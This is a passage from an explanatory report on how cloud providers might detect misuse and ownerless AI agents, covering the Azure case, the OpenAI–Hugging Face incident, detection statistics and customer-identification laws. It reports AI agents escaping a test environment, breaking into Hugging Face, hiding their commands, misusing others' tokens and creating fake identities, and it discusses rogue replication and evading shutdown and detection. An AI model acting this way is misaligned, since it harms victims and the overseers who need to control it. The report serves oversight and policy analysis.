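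The records could not show whether the files were phone calls. Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting and said some of the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Microsoft therefore acted on outside testimony about the content and on its own evidence about the account.

The provider also had richer evidence than the operational metadata it holds on most customers. A government with a large contract deals with account managers and engineers, who write emails about what it wants, while the bookseller ordered her server through a web page and left no such emails.

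### Did people at Microsoft already know?

Some of the reporting suggests that Microsoft had the information all along. An intelligence source told the reporters that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had heard that the unit was running out of space for audio files, and added, "It's pretty clear what it is." One leaked document describes daily contact between the two organisations.

If this is true, the obstacle was partly that people who could have guessed the purpose did not tell anyone willing to act on it, which better measurements would not have fixed. Microsoft denies any awareness. The Israeli military went further and said, after the article appeared, that Microsoft had not been working with it on storing or processing data. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that Microsoft later confirmed that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands.

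The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) reported the outcome in early June 2026. Covington had finished its work, and its factual findings had not changed. Microsoft lists five follow-up steps:

- stronger checks before it signs national-security contracts
- a review of how it handles employees' security clearances outside the United States
- periodic reviews of its policies on acceptable use
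- more guidance for employees
- a channel through which employees can report concerns, anonymously if they wish

None of these is an automated search of usage records. Microsoft seems to have concluded that its staff are more likely to notice this kind of misuse than its telemetry is to reveal it. The review of clearances may have a similar purpose, since an employee with a foreign security clearance might not be allowed to tell head office what a customer is doing.

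Disabling the subscriptions did not necessarily end the activity. An Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek says that Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the military from moving the work to any of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Microsoft's summary cites public reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. That provider would see a large new storage order, but it could also have learned about the case from the Guardian.

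### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

Hugging Face is also a provider, since it hosts AI models and datasets that developers share, but in this case it was the victim. The attackers were agents running on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model.

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report explains that the company was measuring how well the models could find and exploit security flaws. It had turned off some safeguards for the test and put the agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers, and went looking for them.

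They launched the attack from a sandbox on Modal, a cloud company that runs customers' AI workloads. A Modal customer had left the sandbox open to anyone on the internet. Times below are in UTC.

| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents in OpenAI's tests reach the public internet. |
| 9, 02:28 | The agents take the first action that Hugging Face was later able to recover. |
| 9, 04:01 | They run the first recovered administrator-level command on an outside sandbox. |
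| 11, a Saturday | They enter Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 13, 14:14 | The recovered record ends. Hugging Face cuts off access that day. |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 | A security alert goes off inside OpenAI. |
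| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 | OpenAI announces its models' involvement. |

The time of the first sandbox command comes from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a secondary account of Hugging Face's timeline.

### Who detected the attack, and from what

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its monitoring uses a language model to sort security alerts from everyday noise. Several signals together revealed the break-in. The disclosure does not give the time of the first alarm. Dubach estimates that the activity inside Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so raising the alarm or responding to it took up to that long.

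Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a staff member within minutes, "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters, an average of one action every 22 seconds over the four and a half days. The real total may be higher, because the count includes only actions that investigators could recover. Most of the actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

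Much of this record came from outside Hugging Face. While stopping the intrusion, its staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox on Modal, then matched the logged commands to records from their own servers. The agents had encrypted many of their commands. Hugging Face first tried to decipher these with commercial models, but the models' safety rules blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then deciphered most of them with GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines.

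The most detailed evidence of the attack was therefore in logs on a machine that Modal hosted. But the logs were inside a customer's sandbox, which makes them customer content. The victim read them after tracing the attack to the sandbox.

Hugging Face could tell from this evidence that an autonomous agent system was attacking it, but not who was running the system or which model the agents used.

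### What Modal has said

Modal says that nobody compromised its platform or the isolation between its customers. The agents got into an application that one customer had designed to run code from anyone on the internet and had published without requiring a login. Other customers' workloads were unaffected. Modal adds that applications are never this open by default, and advises customers to restrict who can connect and what the machine can reach.

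Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, gave Fortune much the same account (Nolan, 2026, *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*). Forlini reports that Hugging Face then updated its post to clarify that Modal's infrastructure had not been compromised.

Nothing in these public statements shows that Modal noticed the attack while it was happening, or when Modal first learned of it. Modal may have seen something and chosen not to discuss it, since its statements are mainly about whether its defences failed.

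Modal could easily have noticed nothing. The sandbox was meant to run strangers' code, so unfamiliar programs were normal there. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a Bloomberg report, cites Axios as saying that the sandbox was associated with CyberGym, an earlier test of AI models' cybersecurity skills. Even software that looked like an attack could have been part of a legitimate test. Connections to Hugging Face would also be ordinary on a platform whose customers build AI. On July 12, the agents used the sandbox to download a private 731-megabyte file, which is much smaller than many AI models.

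Modal offers its customers monitoring tools, but there is no sign that this customer was using them to watch the sandbox. Jingxuan He, one of the researchers behind CyberGym, told Bloomberg that he didn't know who had set up the sandbox.

### How OpenAI made the connection

The July 19 alert concerned unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems, where agents had been gaining access they weren't supposed to have. OpenAI says those actions were not part of the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

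While investigating, OpenAI's staff found login credentials for Hugging Face in files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own response to the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Willison (2026) describes this exchange in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

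Neither company could have worked this out as quickly from its own records. Hugging Face had thousands of commands from an unknown attacker, and OpenAI had misbehaving agents but no known victim. The link also depended on someone being there to make the request.

Reuters reported that OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI had been alerted. OpenAI said the reporting contained inaccuracies but did not elaborate, according to a later Reuters article carried by Khaleej Times, *How OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026). The dates OpenAI later published support the claim that it noticed late, since its alert came six days after the last recovered action.

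Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Around May 26, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool reported suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. On July 5, after a server outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed the tests on July 7, but agents were on the internet the next day.

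OpenAI's difficulty was different from Modal's. It owned the agents, ran the machines and had working alarms, but its staff judged the early alarms less serious than they were. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not understand the significance of the agents' messages when they dealt with the July outage.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI. The company asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour, but only for July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The May and June warnings and the discovery on July 20 fall outside that period.

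### First alarms and delays

The table also includes two earlier cases. Providers suspended Charles Parks's accounts because of unpaid bills, and mining by the agent ROME set off a firewall during its training.

| Incident | First alarm | Provider's own evidence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli defence ministry on Azure | Journalists, using insiders and leaked documents | Storage use in the Netherlands; use of AI services | Up to about three and a half years from the start of the joint work to the article; 50 days more to the announced shutdown |
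| OpenAI's agents, using a sandbox on Modal | Hugging Face, the victim | Modal has published none | Up to two and a half days for Hugging Face; 11 days from the first recovered action for OpenAI to make the link; unknown for Modal |
| Parks's mining fraud | The providers | Unpaid balances and unusual usage | Not published; the fraud lasted about eight months |
| ROME's mining | A managed firewall | Blocked or suspicious connections | Not published |

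The table can't include cases that nobody noticed, so it probably makes detection look better than it is. Suppose there were 20 conspicuous cases and 200 quiet ones, and somebody noticed 90% of the conspicuous cases and 2% of the quiet ones. A list of known incidents would contain 18 conspicuous cases and four quiet ones, even though quiet misuse was ten times as common. The delays in the table are also likely to be too short on average, because misuse that is still going on has no end date.

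The Hugging Face investigation also uncovered a less conspicuous case. On May 26, agents in a separate research workload at OpenAI used other people's exposed login tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and run a small application there. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this to the July attack. Its report does not indicate that Hugging Face or the tokens' owners had noticed, and the public learned of it three months later.

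## Would a paying, quiet AI agent with no owner be noticed?

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents used other people's login tokens to run a small application on Hugging Face, in an incident separate from the July attack on the company. The tokens' owners could have complained. If an agent with no owner rents a server with its own money, nobody is in that position. The provider might still notice it, most likely because the agent failed a check or missed a payment, or because an outsider reported it. The provider's own measurements would probably not be enough, since a lawful automated business can produce the same ones.

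### Signal by signal

The agent could rent a small server and pay a model company for each decision, or rent GPUs and run a model itself. The table covers an agent that pays on time and attacks nobody.

| Signal | Small server, with answers from a model company | Own model on rented GPUs | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | Might stop it on the first day | Might stop it on the first day, or when it asks for GPUs | New contact details and a scripted browser look like fraud, so the provider may refuse a suspected thief. Afterwards it rarely checks again. |
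| Payment | Shows nothing wrong | Shows nothing wrong, though the sums are much larger | Billing checks look for customers who don't pay. |
| Flow data | Shows that the machine uses a language model | Shows very little, perhaps one large download | Many shops, banks and hobbyists connect to the same companies. |
| Resource use | Shows a nearly idle machine | Shows that the GPUs are busy, probably with AI | Load depends on the work and not on who benefits from it. |
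| Complaints | None, unless somebody who deals with the agent objects | None, unless somebody who deals with the agent objects | There is no victim and no stranger with a surprising bill. |

The small-server agent is harder for a cloud provider to notice, partly because it spends most of its money elsewhere. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists about how outsiders might detect AI systems that have slipped out of human control. They estimate that a highly active agent could generate 5 million tokens a day, at a cost of about $75. That is about $2,250 over 30 days. If the server costs $10 a month, the cloud provider receives less than half a percent of what the agent spends.

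The model company is much more likely to notice, because it could see from the text of the requests that the instructions never seem to come from a person. But a business that runs AI tasks overnight also sends requests with nobody at the keyboard, so the model company would have to read a lot of text to tell the two apart, and it might still be wrong.

An agent that runs its own model has a larger bill with the cloud provider. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that a model near the frontier needs at least eight to sixteen GPUs. At an assumed $2 an hour each, eight would cost about $11,500 a month. Other interviewees thought that models that run on cheap consumer hardware reason poorly, so for now a capable agent would probably need to rent roughly that many GPUs. The provider's sales team may well call a new customer who spends that much to sell them more GPUs, and if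 the team can never reach a person, it might start to wonder why.

### Unusual, AI-driven or ownerless?

A provider that looks into an account might find that its work is unusual, that the work involves AI, or that nobody owns the account. These findings need different evidence and are easily confused. Much of what people call "detecting rogue agents" would, even if it worked, show only that an account was unusual or used AI.

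A provider can flag an unusual account by comparing it with its own past or with similar accounts, but the first comparison will show no change if an agent has run the account from the first day. This approach also has a generally poor record. A security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues about years of attempts to flag odd server and browser behaviour automatically, and said "we never really succeeded at that". Handwritten signatures for known threats worked better.

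There are no confirmed examples of unowned agents from which to write such a signature. Bollinger and colleagues say they could not validate their methods against real incidents of lost control, because nobody had confirmed any. They wrote in June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and before the public learned of the smaller May incident. The agents in the July attack are now a confirmed example of AI that escaped a test, but they had an owner, who paid for the machines and eventually shut them down.

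Establishing that AI is involved is easier. Advanced models run at a fairly small number of companies, and an agent that uses one has to connect to it repeatedly. The cybersecurity director called monitoring traffic to those companies' addresses "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". Bollinger and colleagues agree that this is among the most valuable signals, but add that ordinary developers now send so much of the same traffic that its volume is weak evidence. Only unusual scale or timing would stand out.

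One interviewee, a software engineer, doubted that technical traces could separate agents from people. "It will be futile to try and determine the differences between them", the engineer said, and recommended watching for harmful conduct, whoever is behind it. That seems sensible for spam or break-ins, which the provider wants to stop whether a person or a program is responsible. But it would not help the provider notice an agent that does no harm.

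Ownership is even harder to detect because it depends on who agreed to the contract, who would answer a letter from the provider, and who would have to pay if the agent damaged something. A provider can't see any of this in processor or network activity.

Suppose a man sets up an agent to collect hotel prices for his travel website, then later closes the website and forgets the agent, which keeps paying its bills from an account that still has money in it. The day after he forgets it, the server connects to the same addresses, uses the same processor time and runs up the same charges as the day before, so the provider can't tell from these measurements that he has forgotten it.

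Lawful businesses often produce this pattern. A service that checks whether other companies' websites are working, or one that publishes exchange rates, may run for years without anyone touching it. The provider can see from its request log that nobody has signed in to an account for twelve months, but the same would be true of the bookseller if her website never broke. Engineers generally regard a system that needs no attention as a success.

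An unowned agent might run on the account of a verified company, perhaps one that has paid promptly for years. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes copies of an agent that keep running without anyone's authorisation after an organisation believes it has shut them down. Outsiders could still trace the copies' actions to the organisation that first deployed them, although nobody there is overseeing them. The provider might settle the matter with one email to the company, because somebody there could reply that they thought they had switched the agent off. That email would go to the agent if it had opened the account itself.

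### Ten agents in a million accounts

If unowned agents are rare, even a good test would mostly flag the wrong accounts. In a hypothetical example, a provider has a million accounts, ten of which belong to unowned agents. Its test flags 95% of the unowned agents and 5% of the other accounts, so it correctly flags about ten accounts and wrongly flags about 50,000.

On average, the test finds 9.5 of the ten agents. It also flags 5% of the 999,990 ordinary accounts, or about 50,000. The share of flags that are right is therefore

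agents found ÷ (agents found + false alarms) = 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 49,999.5)

which is about 1 in 5,300. If an analyst spent 15 minutes on each flagged account, the whole list would take 12,500 hours, more than six years of full-time work for one person. At the end of each quarter of an hour, the analyst would usually have only the same kinds of metadata that the test had already used. If the provider instead closed every flagged account, it would lose 5% of its customers to remove nine or ten agents.

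Lowering the false alarm rate helps a great deal, but the rate has to be extremely low before most flags are right. The table keeps the other assumptions the same.

| False alarms among ordinary accounts | Accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 50,000 | 1 in 5,300 |
| 1% | About 10,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.1% | About 1,010 | 1 in 106 |
| 1 in 105,000 | 19 | 1 in 2 |

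The last row is the break-even point, at which the test raises 9.5 false alarms for the 9.5 agents it finds. Even showing that a test was that accurate would be hard. By a common statistical rule, if an event never happens in N trials, its true rate is probably (with 95% confidence) below 3 ÷ N. The provider would therefore have to run the test on about 315,000 accounts that it knew had owners and get no false alarms. It would also need known unowned agents to check the 95% figure, and it has none. The best laboratory classifiers have scored around 95%, but on easier questions, such as which of ten known kinds of neural network a job was training.

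Flagging only accounts that fail several tests could reduce false alarms, but the tests' mistakes would be related, which limits the benefit. If their mistakes were unrelated and their error rates were the same, about 2,500 ordinary accounts and nine agents would fail the first two tests, and after four tests more than half of the flags would be right. But a company's unattended AI service connects to a model company, keeps a steady pace and never has a human visitor, all for the same reason, so it could fail every test. The fourth test would then remove hardly any of the false alarms left by the first three.

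A perfect test for AI wouldn't single out the agents with no owner either. Suppose that 2% of the accounts, or 20,000, run lawful AI agents. The test would flag 20,010 accounts, and only ten of them, or 1 in 2,001, would have no owner. That share would fall as more businesses adopted agents.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that ten of the million accounts are unowned agents. If there were 1,000, about one in 54 of the original test's flags would be correct, which a fraud team could probably work with. Nobody knows the real number, and it might be zero at most providers, in which case every flag would be wrong.

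### Could anyone shut such agents down?

So far the agent has stayed on one account. Researchers have worried more about agents that earn money and multiply. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to do all of the following:

- make money, for example by freelance work or cybercrime,
- use money or other resources to get more computing power, and
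- install itself on new systems and improve itself.

The definition does not require that a model be able to escape from its developer, because somebody might already have leaked or stolen it.

In 2024 METR, the research organisation that later examined OpenAI's runaway agents, developed this into a threat model called rogue replication. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. The worry is that once copies run in many places, closing one account removes only one copy, and the others can start more. If some copies run on clusters in unknown locations, the authorities have no one to send an order to, and shutting down every copy becomes impractical.

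*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on whether governments could still restrain AI, cites METR's work and says that shutting down a catastrophically dangerous agent of this kind could prove "extraordinarily difficult". It cites a report from RAND, an American research institute, that considered measures as extreme as high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and trying to shut down the global internet. Even those might fail, partly because some data centres are shielded against such pulses. But *The Closing Window* also says that some agents might spread widely without being anywhere near able to cause large-scale harm.

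Sceptics reply that it is easier to stop agents from paying for computing power than to prevent crime. A company that rents out servers is a registered business that can switch off any of its machines through its control plane, and governments can require it to find out who its customers are. Each additional copy of an agent also needs another machine and another payment, so a growing population gives investigators more to find. Agents that had lost access to most of the market would have far less computing power than the AI companies, so it is doubtful that they could keep pace with those companies' models.

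*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers AI systems relatively straightforward to shut down while they remain in data centres, but much more difficult once they have spread to other hardware, such as personal computers. To keep them from spreading, it suggests strong identity checks at cloud providers, online financial services and online work platforms.

The weakness in this reply is that the checks would have to apply almost everywhere. Conway Cloud already sells servers without requiring an account, and a country that wanted to attract AI businesses might choose looser rules than its neighbours. A serious international effort could probably keep such agents from renting computing power on a large scale, but it would have much more trouble keeping them from renting any at all.

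The quiet agent on a paid account poses a different problem from METR's because there is no hidden cluster to find. The provider knows which building the agent runs in and could stop it within seconds, but it has no reason to pick that account from the million others. Strict identity checks would help with both problems, but for now cloud companies mostly check whether a customer will pay.

### Can an agent rent a machine by itself?

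The argument about rented computing power assumes that an agent can get through a provider's sign-up process. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* was designed to measure skills of this kind. It consists of 20 evaluations, made up of 65 tasks, that cover four abilities an agent would need to replicate on its own:

- obtaining a copy of its model's weights,
- obtaining money or computing power,
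- installing itself on new machines, and
- keeping its access to those machines over time.

In one evaluation, the agent must open an AWS account, including email and phone verification. In another, it must pass a simple identity check that requires a photograph and a document. The institute ran the evaluations in isolated environments and simulated outside services where it could.

The models did well on tasks with clear interfaces, such as navigating providers' websites and ordering machines of a suitable size, but they failed the identity check completely. The institute concluded that they would face significant barriers to using ordinary financial services without human help. It expected later models to do much better because image generation had improved since the test.

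The best of the seven models had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations. On the hardest versions, it did so for nine. This measure is lenient, because a model that succeeds on only 7% of its attempts has about a 50% chance of at least one success in ten. In a real sign-up process, a provider that compares device fingerprints could notice that the failed attempts came from the same source.

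Later results were much stronger. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were best at obtaining computing power and money and weaker at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them. The institute warned that the tasks were simplified, that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and that it had no evidence of models trying to replicate without being told to. These results are now more than a year old.

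The models' weak spots are less reassuring for a quiet agent than for a spreading one. An agent that stays on one server and pays for it doesn't need to copy itself or keep control of a machine that someone is trying to take back. It needs the skills the models were already best at, and it may not need even those if a person opened the account and then abandoned it.

Later work has gone beyond testing tasks separately. In May 2026, Air and colleagues showed that agents could copy an openly available model from one test machine to the next without human help. However, the agents got the new machines by breaking into deliberately vulnerable servers, not by renting them.

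In August 2026, the UK institute reported that agents had also created identities, in this case without permission. During a cybersecurity test, agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer to approve the code (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). The institute worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the people affected, DataCentreNews UK reports, and it is adding monitoring that can stop out-of-scope actions as they happen. It said the model configurations in the test were not commercially available.

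The incident suggests that a name, an email address and a plausible written history are now poor evidence that an account belongs to a person. Many cloud accounts rest on little more than those and a working payment card. The incident doesn't show that an agent could pass a strict identity check, because the fake identities were online personas, which are much easier to create than a customer record that satisfies a bank.

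### What could still expose it

Growth is the sign a provider could most easily detect. An agent that started with one machine and spent its income on doubling the number every month would have 1,024 after ten months. Long before then, it would reach the quotas on new accounts and have to explain to the provider why it needed more. If it spread the machines over many accounts, the accounts would order the same things in the same way, which is how AWS's engineers recognised a mining campaign. Bollinger and colleagues rate replication as hard to detect from public information but much easier for anyone with access to providers' records. One of their interviewees said that a spreading agent would leave network traces like those of a swarm of bots.

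Healthy young companies also grow quickly, so growth is a useful signal mainly because, at some level of spending, a salesperson, a credit department or a quota reviewer asks what the machines are for. An agent with one small server may never reach that level.

An identity check is stronger evidence than any measurement because it tests ownership directly. Suppose the provider in the earlier example asked all 50,000 flagged customers to prove who was responsible for the account. If none of the agents could do so and 2% of the honest customers ignored the request, about 1,000 accounts would remain. Roughly 1 in 106 of them would be an unowned agent, compared with 1 in 5,300 before. Almost all the remaining accounts would still belong to busy or forgetful people, so the provider would need a second round of questions before closing any. It would also have inconvenienced 50,000 customers to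 find fewer than ten agents.

The check also has to be one that an agent cannot pass. Asking for a written explanation would be nearly useless, since language models are good at writing them. The provider would get better evidence by comparing a document with an official register than by accepting a picture of the document. It would also have to repeat the check, since the man with the travel website would have passed on the day he signed up. Providers have little reason to do that while the customer pays the bills.

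Many such agents would most likely stop when a payment failed. An agent with $10,000 and no income, spending $75 a day on a model and $10 a month on a server, would run out of money in a little over four months. One that did a tenth as much work would last about three and a half years. If an agent paid with an abandoned card, the card would eventually expire. An agent that tried to make money through crime would soon have victims, and one that did lawful work would deal with clients and payment companies, some of which run their own identity checks.

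But the provider can't learn from a failed payment what it had been hosting. It would send reminders that no person read, suspend the account and eventually close it, as it does with thousands of customers who lose interest in a project. The agent would stop running, leaving a small unpaid debt in the provider's records.

Outside tips have uncovered misuse that providers' measurements missed, as the Guardian's reporting on Azure did, and they could do the same here. A tip could come from someone who knew the account's original owner, or from anyone who dealt with the agent, such as a client who hired it online and could never get a person on a call. The main advantage of a tip is that it identifies a specific account. Even if only one tip in 20 were right, an investigator following tips would succeed about 260 times as often as one working through the flags in the example. A credible tip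 also gives the provider a reason to look at records it would otherwise leave alone.

A quiet agent gives few people any reason to report it, and those who do have a reason may not know where to send the report. Bollinger and colleagues say that when an agent runs on private hardware, where no provider is watching, reports from people who dealt with it may be the only sign outsiders ever get. Several public databases collect reports of AI incidents, but no government or company has committed to investigating them. Each report also depends on somebody noticing the agent, understanding what it was and bothering to report it.

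## What would laws and proposals add to what providers know?

Cloud providers earn nothing by finding out who is behind an account whose bills are paid, so stronger checks would probably have to be required by law. When a quiet AI agent runs on its servers, a provider may not know who opened the account, what the work is for, or who is responsible for the account today. Some governments have tried to make providers collect this information, but European law limits how far governments can go in making providers monitor everyone.

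### A US plan to identify foreign customers

The US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule that would make American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. It covers virtual machines, bare-metal servers and even free trials, and has no minimum size. According to the text in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, a provider would have to collect at least:

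- the customer's full legal or business name,
- an address, and the places from which the customer will use the service,
- the means and source of payment, including any cryptocurrency wallet,
- an email address and telephone number, and
- the internet addresses that the customer uses to reach or manage the account, with the date and time of each use.

If the customer is a company, the provider would also have to identify its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who has substantial control over it or owns at least 25%. The provider could verify these details with documents, other methods, or both. If it still had doubts, it could refuse the account, restrict it, monitor it more closely or close it. It would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, and would periodically check that they were still accurate.

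The rule defines a customer as "any individual or entity" that contracts with the provider, an individual as a natural person, and an entity as an organisation of some kind, so an agent with no owner doesn't fit. An honest identity check could therefore never succeed, and the provider would have to treat the agent as a customer it couldn't identify.

But the detailed checks apply only to foreign customers. If the bookseller is American, the provider has to establish that, and the rest of the rule then doesn't apply to her account. It also wouldn't apply to an agent left running on a forgotten American account.

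The rule also has an exemption that could make it useless here. A provider could avoid the identification duties by running an approved programme to deter abuse, which would look for "red flags" such as suspicious identity documents, odd account activity, or warnings from customers and the police. Large providers already do much of this, so they would probably apply for the exemption. They would then rely on signs of malicious activity instead of identity checks. A harmless agent is unlikely to produce those signs, though an identity check might expose it.

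The department could assess a provider's compliance every year or more often, request an audit, recommend changes and review the provider's transactions. It could also ban or restrict accounts for a foreign person or country linked to cyberattacks, for up to 365 days at a time.

Providers would also have to report foreign customers' transactions when they knew the transactions could result in the training of a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. The department left the technical threshold to later rules.

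None of this appears to be in force. AGORA still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, and the department does not seem to have issued a final version since. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order on AI, one of the two executive orders behind the rule. The other, from 2021, concerns cyberattacks and is the basis for the identity checks.

### India's customer register

India's rule goes further by covering domestic customers too. In directions issued on April 28, 2022, CERT-In (2022), the government's computer emergency team, told cloud companies, data centres and sellers of virtual private servers to register their customers. The duty also applies to providers of virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a user's traffic through another computer. Internet Society's *Strengthening the Internet* (2022) lists the fields to be recorded, which include customers' validated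 names, addresses and phone numbers, the internet addresses they receive, why they hired the service, and their "ownership patterns".

Providers must keep this register for at least five years after a customer leaves. They must also keep logs for all their computer systems for a rolling 180 days, which is also the longest Google Cloud usually keeps the records it generates. Conventus Law notes that official guidance lets companies store logs abroad if CERT-In can obtain them on request. Companies must report a break-in or data leak within six hours of identifying it, according to Global Voices' *India pushes for storage of private data using technology built for anonymity* (2022). CERT-In can also order them to act or hand over information, and refusing can lead to a fine or up to a year in prison under India's Information Technology Act.

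The directions cover all three missing facts, and they apply to a $10 server as much as to a data centre full of GPUs. A provider can check a name against a document, but it has little means of checking a stated purpose. The stated purpose could also be accurate even if an agent filled in the form, for example if it wrote "price comparison service" and then compared prices.

Validating names and addresses also proved hard to do quickly, and CERT-In (2022) postponed that part of the duty in a second notice two months after the directions appeared. Registration is a one-time check, so it would not reveal that the man with the hotel-price agent had later forgotten about the agent.

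### Renting advanced chips from another country

The newest identification law concerns access to AI chips. US export rules have long restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent them in a data centre elsewhere. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026) issued a rule to close this route. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

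Anyone who supplies covered chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or one of a group of countries under US arms embargoes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) counts 22 countries in the group, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

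The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with, so a chip doesn't score higher just because it runs faster on shorter numbers. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, equates the threshold to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, which works out to about 16,000 units each. An agent that rents eight such chips uses about 128,000 units, roughly 1% of the threshold.

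Even so, this is a low threshold for AI regulation. Under the assumptions in Heim and colleagues' example, 750 H100s would take nearly 20 years to perform the 10^26 operations that triggered reporting under the revoked 2023 order. The rule therefore covers far smaller customers than that order did, but only if their parent company is in a location the rule targets.

Exporters have to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that if a data centre can't or won't supply enough information, the exporter has to resolve this before shipping. The duty can also arise later, when a data centre that already has the chips starts renting them to restricted companies. Existing arrangements need a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027.

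Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that cloud operators may need to know their customers' customers. This would be new information for providers that now deal only with a reseller. They would be checking a company's nationality, though, and an agent with no owner has no headquarters or parent company to check.

The rule's legal basis may be weak. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was outside its export rules, because the seller ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the change a significant shift and notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it this power. That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access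 Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). It had not passed the Senate when NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* appeared. Under its own policy, Nvidia has meanwhile stopped selling AI chips to buyers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies.

### What European law stops governments from demanding

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to all online intermediaries since February 2024, bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what customers store or transmit, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. Cloud companies count as hosting services under the Act, so a member country couldn't order them to search every account for suspicious agents.

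Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host isn't liable for illegal material that a customer stores if it doesn't know about the material, or if it acts quickly once it finds out. The host must give people a way to report illegal content, and a precise enough report can count as knowledge. Fines under the Act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

The Act restricts blanket monitoring orders from the state but does not ban monitoring. A provider may investigate on its own initiative, in good faith, without losing its protection, and authorities may still send it orders about a specific customer. Another reason the Act does little about a quiet agent is that the duty to act concerns illegal content. If somebody reported a harmless agent that nobody owned, the provider would know about the agent but would have no illegal content to remove.

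Data-protection law limits what providers can do with the records. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal ground to process personal data, may keep it only as long as necessary, and risks a fine of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Flow records often fall under these rules because an internet address can identify a person. The regulation recognises network security and fraud prevention as legitimate interests, which gives a provider a fair argument for searching its flow records for attacks. Searching for customers merely because they lack an owner would need a new justification.

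An agent with no owner has no privacy rights of its own under the GDPR, which protects living people. But the provider can't know in advance which accounts have no owner, so it has to protect them all. The agent's traffic also contains the addresses of people it deals with.

A European version of India's logging rule would probably face a legal challenge, because European courts have been strict about storing traffic data in bulk. In 2014, the EU's highest court struck down a law that required telephone and internet companies to keep records of all customers' communications for six months to two years. Cloud hosts aren't in the same legal position as telecommunications companies, though, and later rulings have allowed narrower retention.

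### Checks that begin with the largest customers

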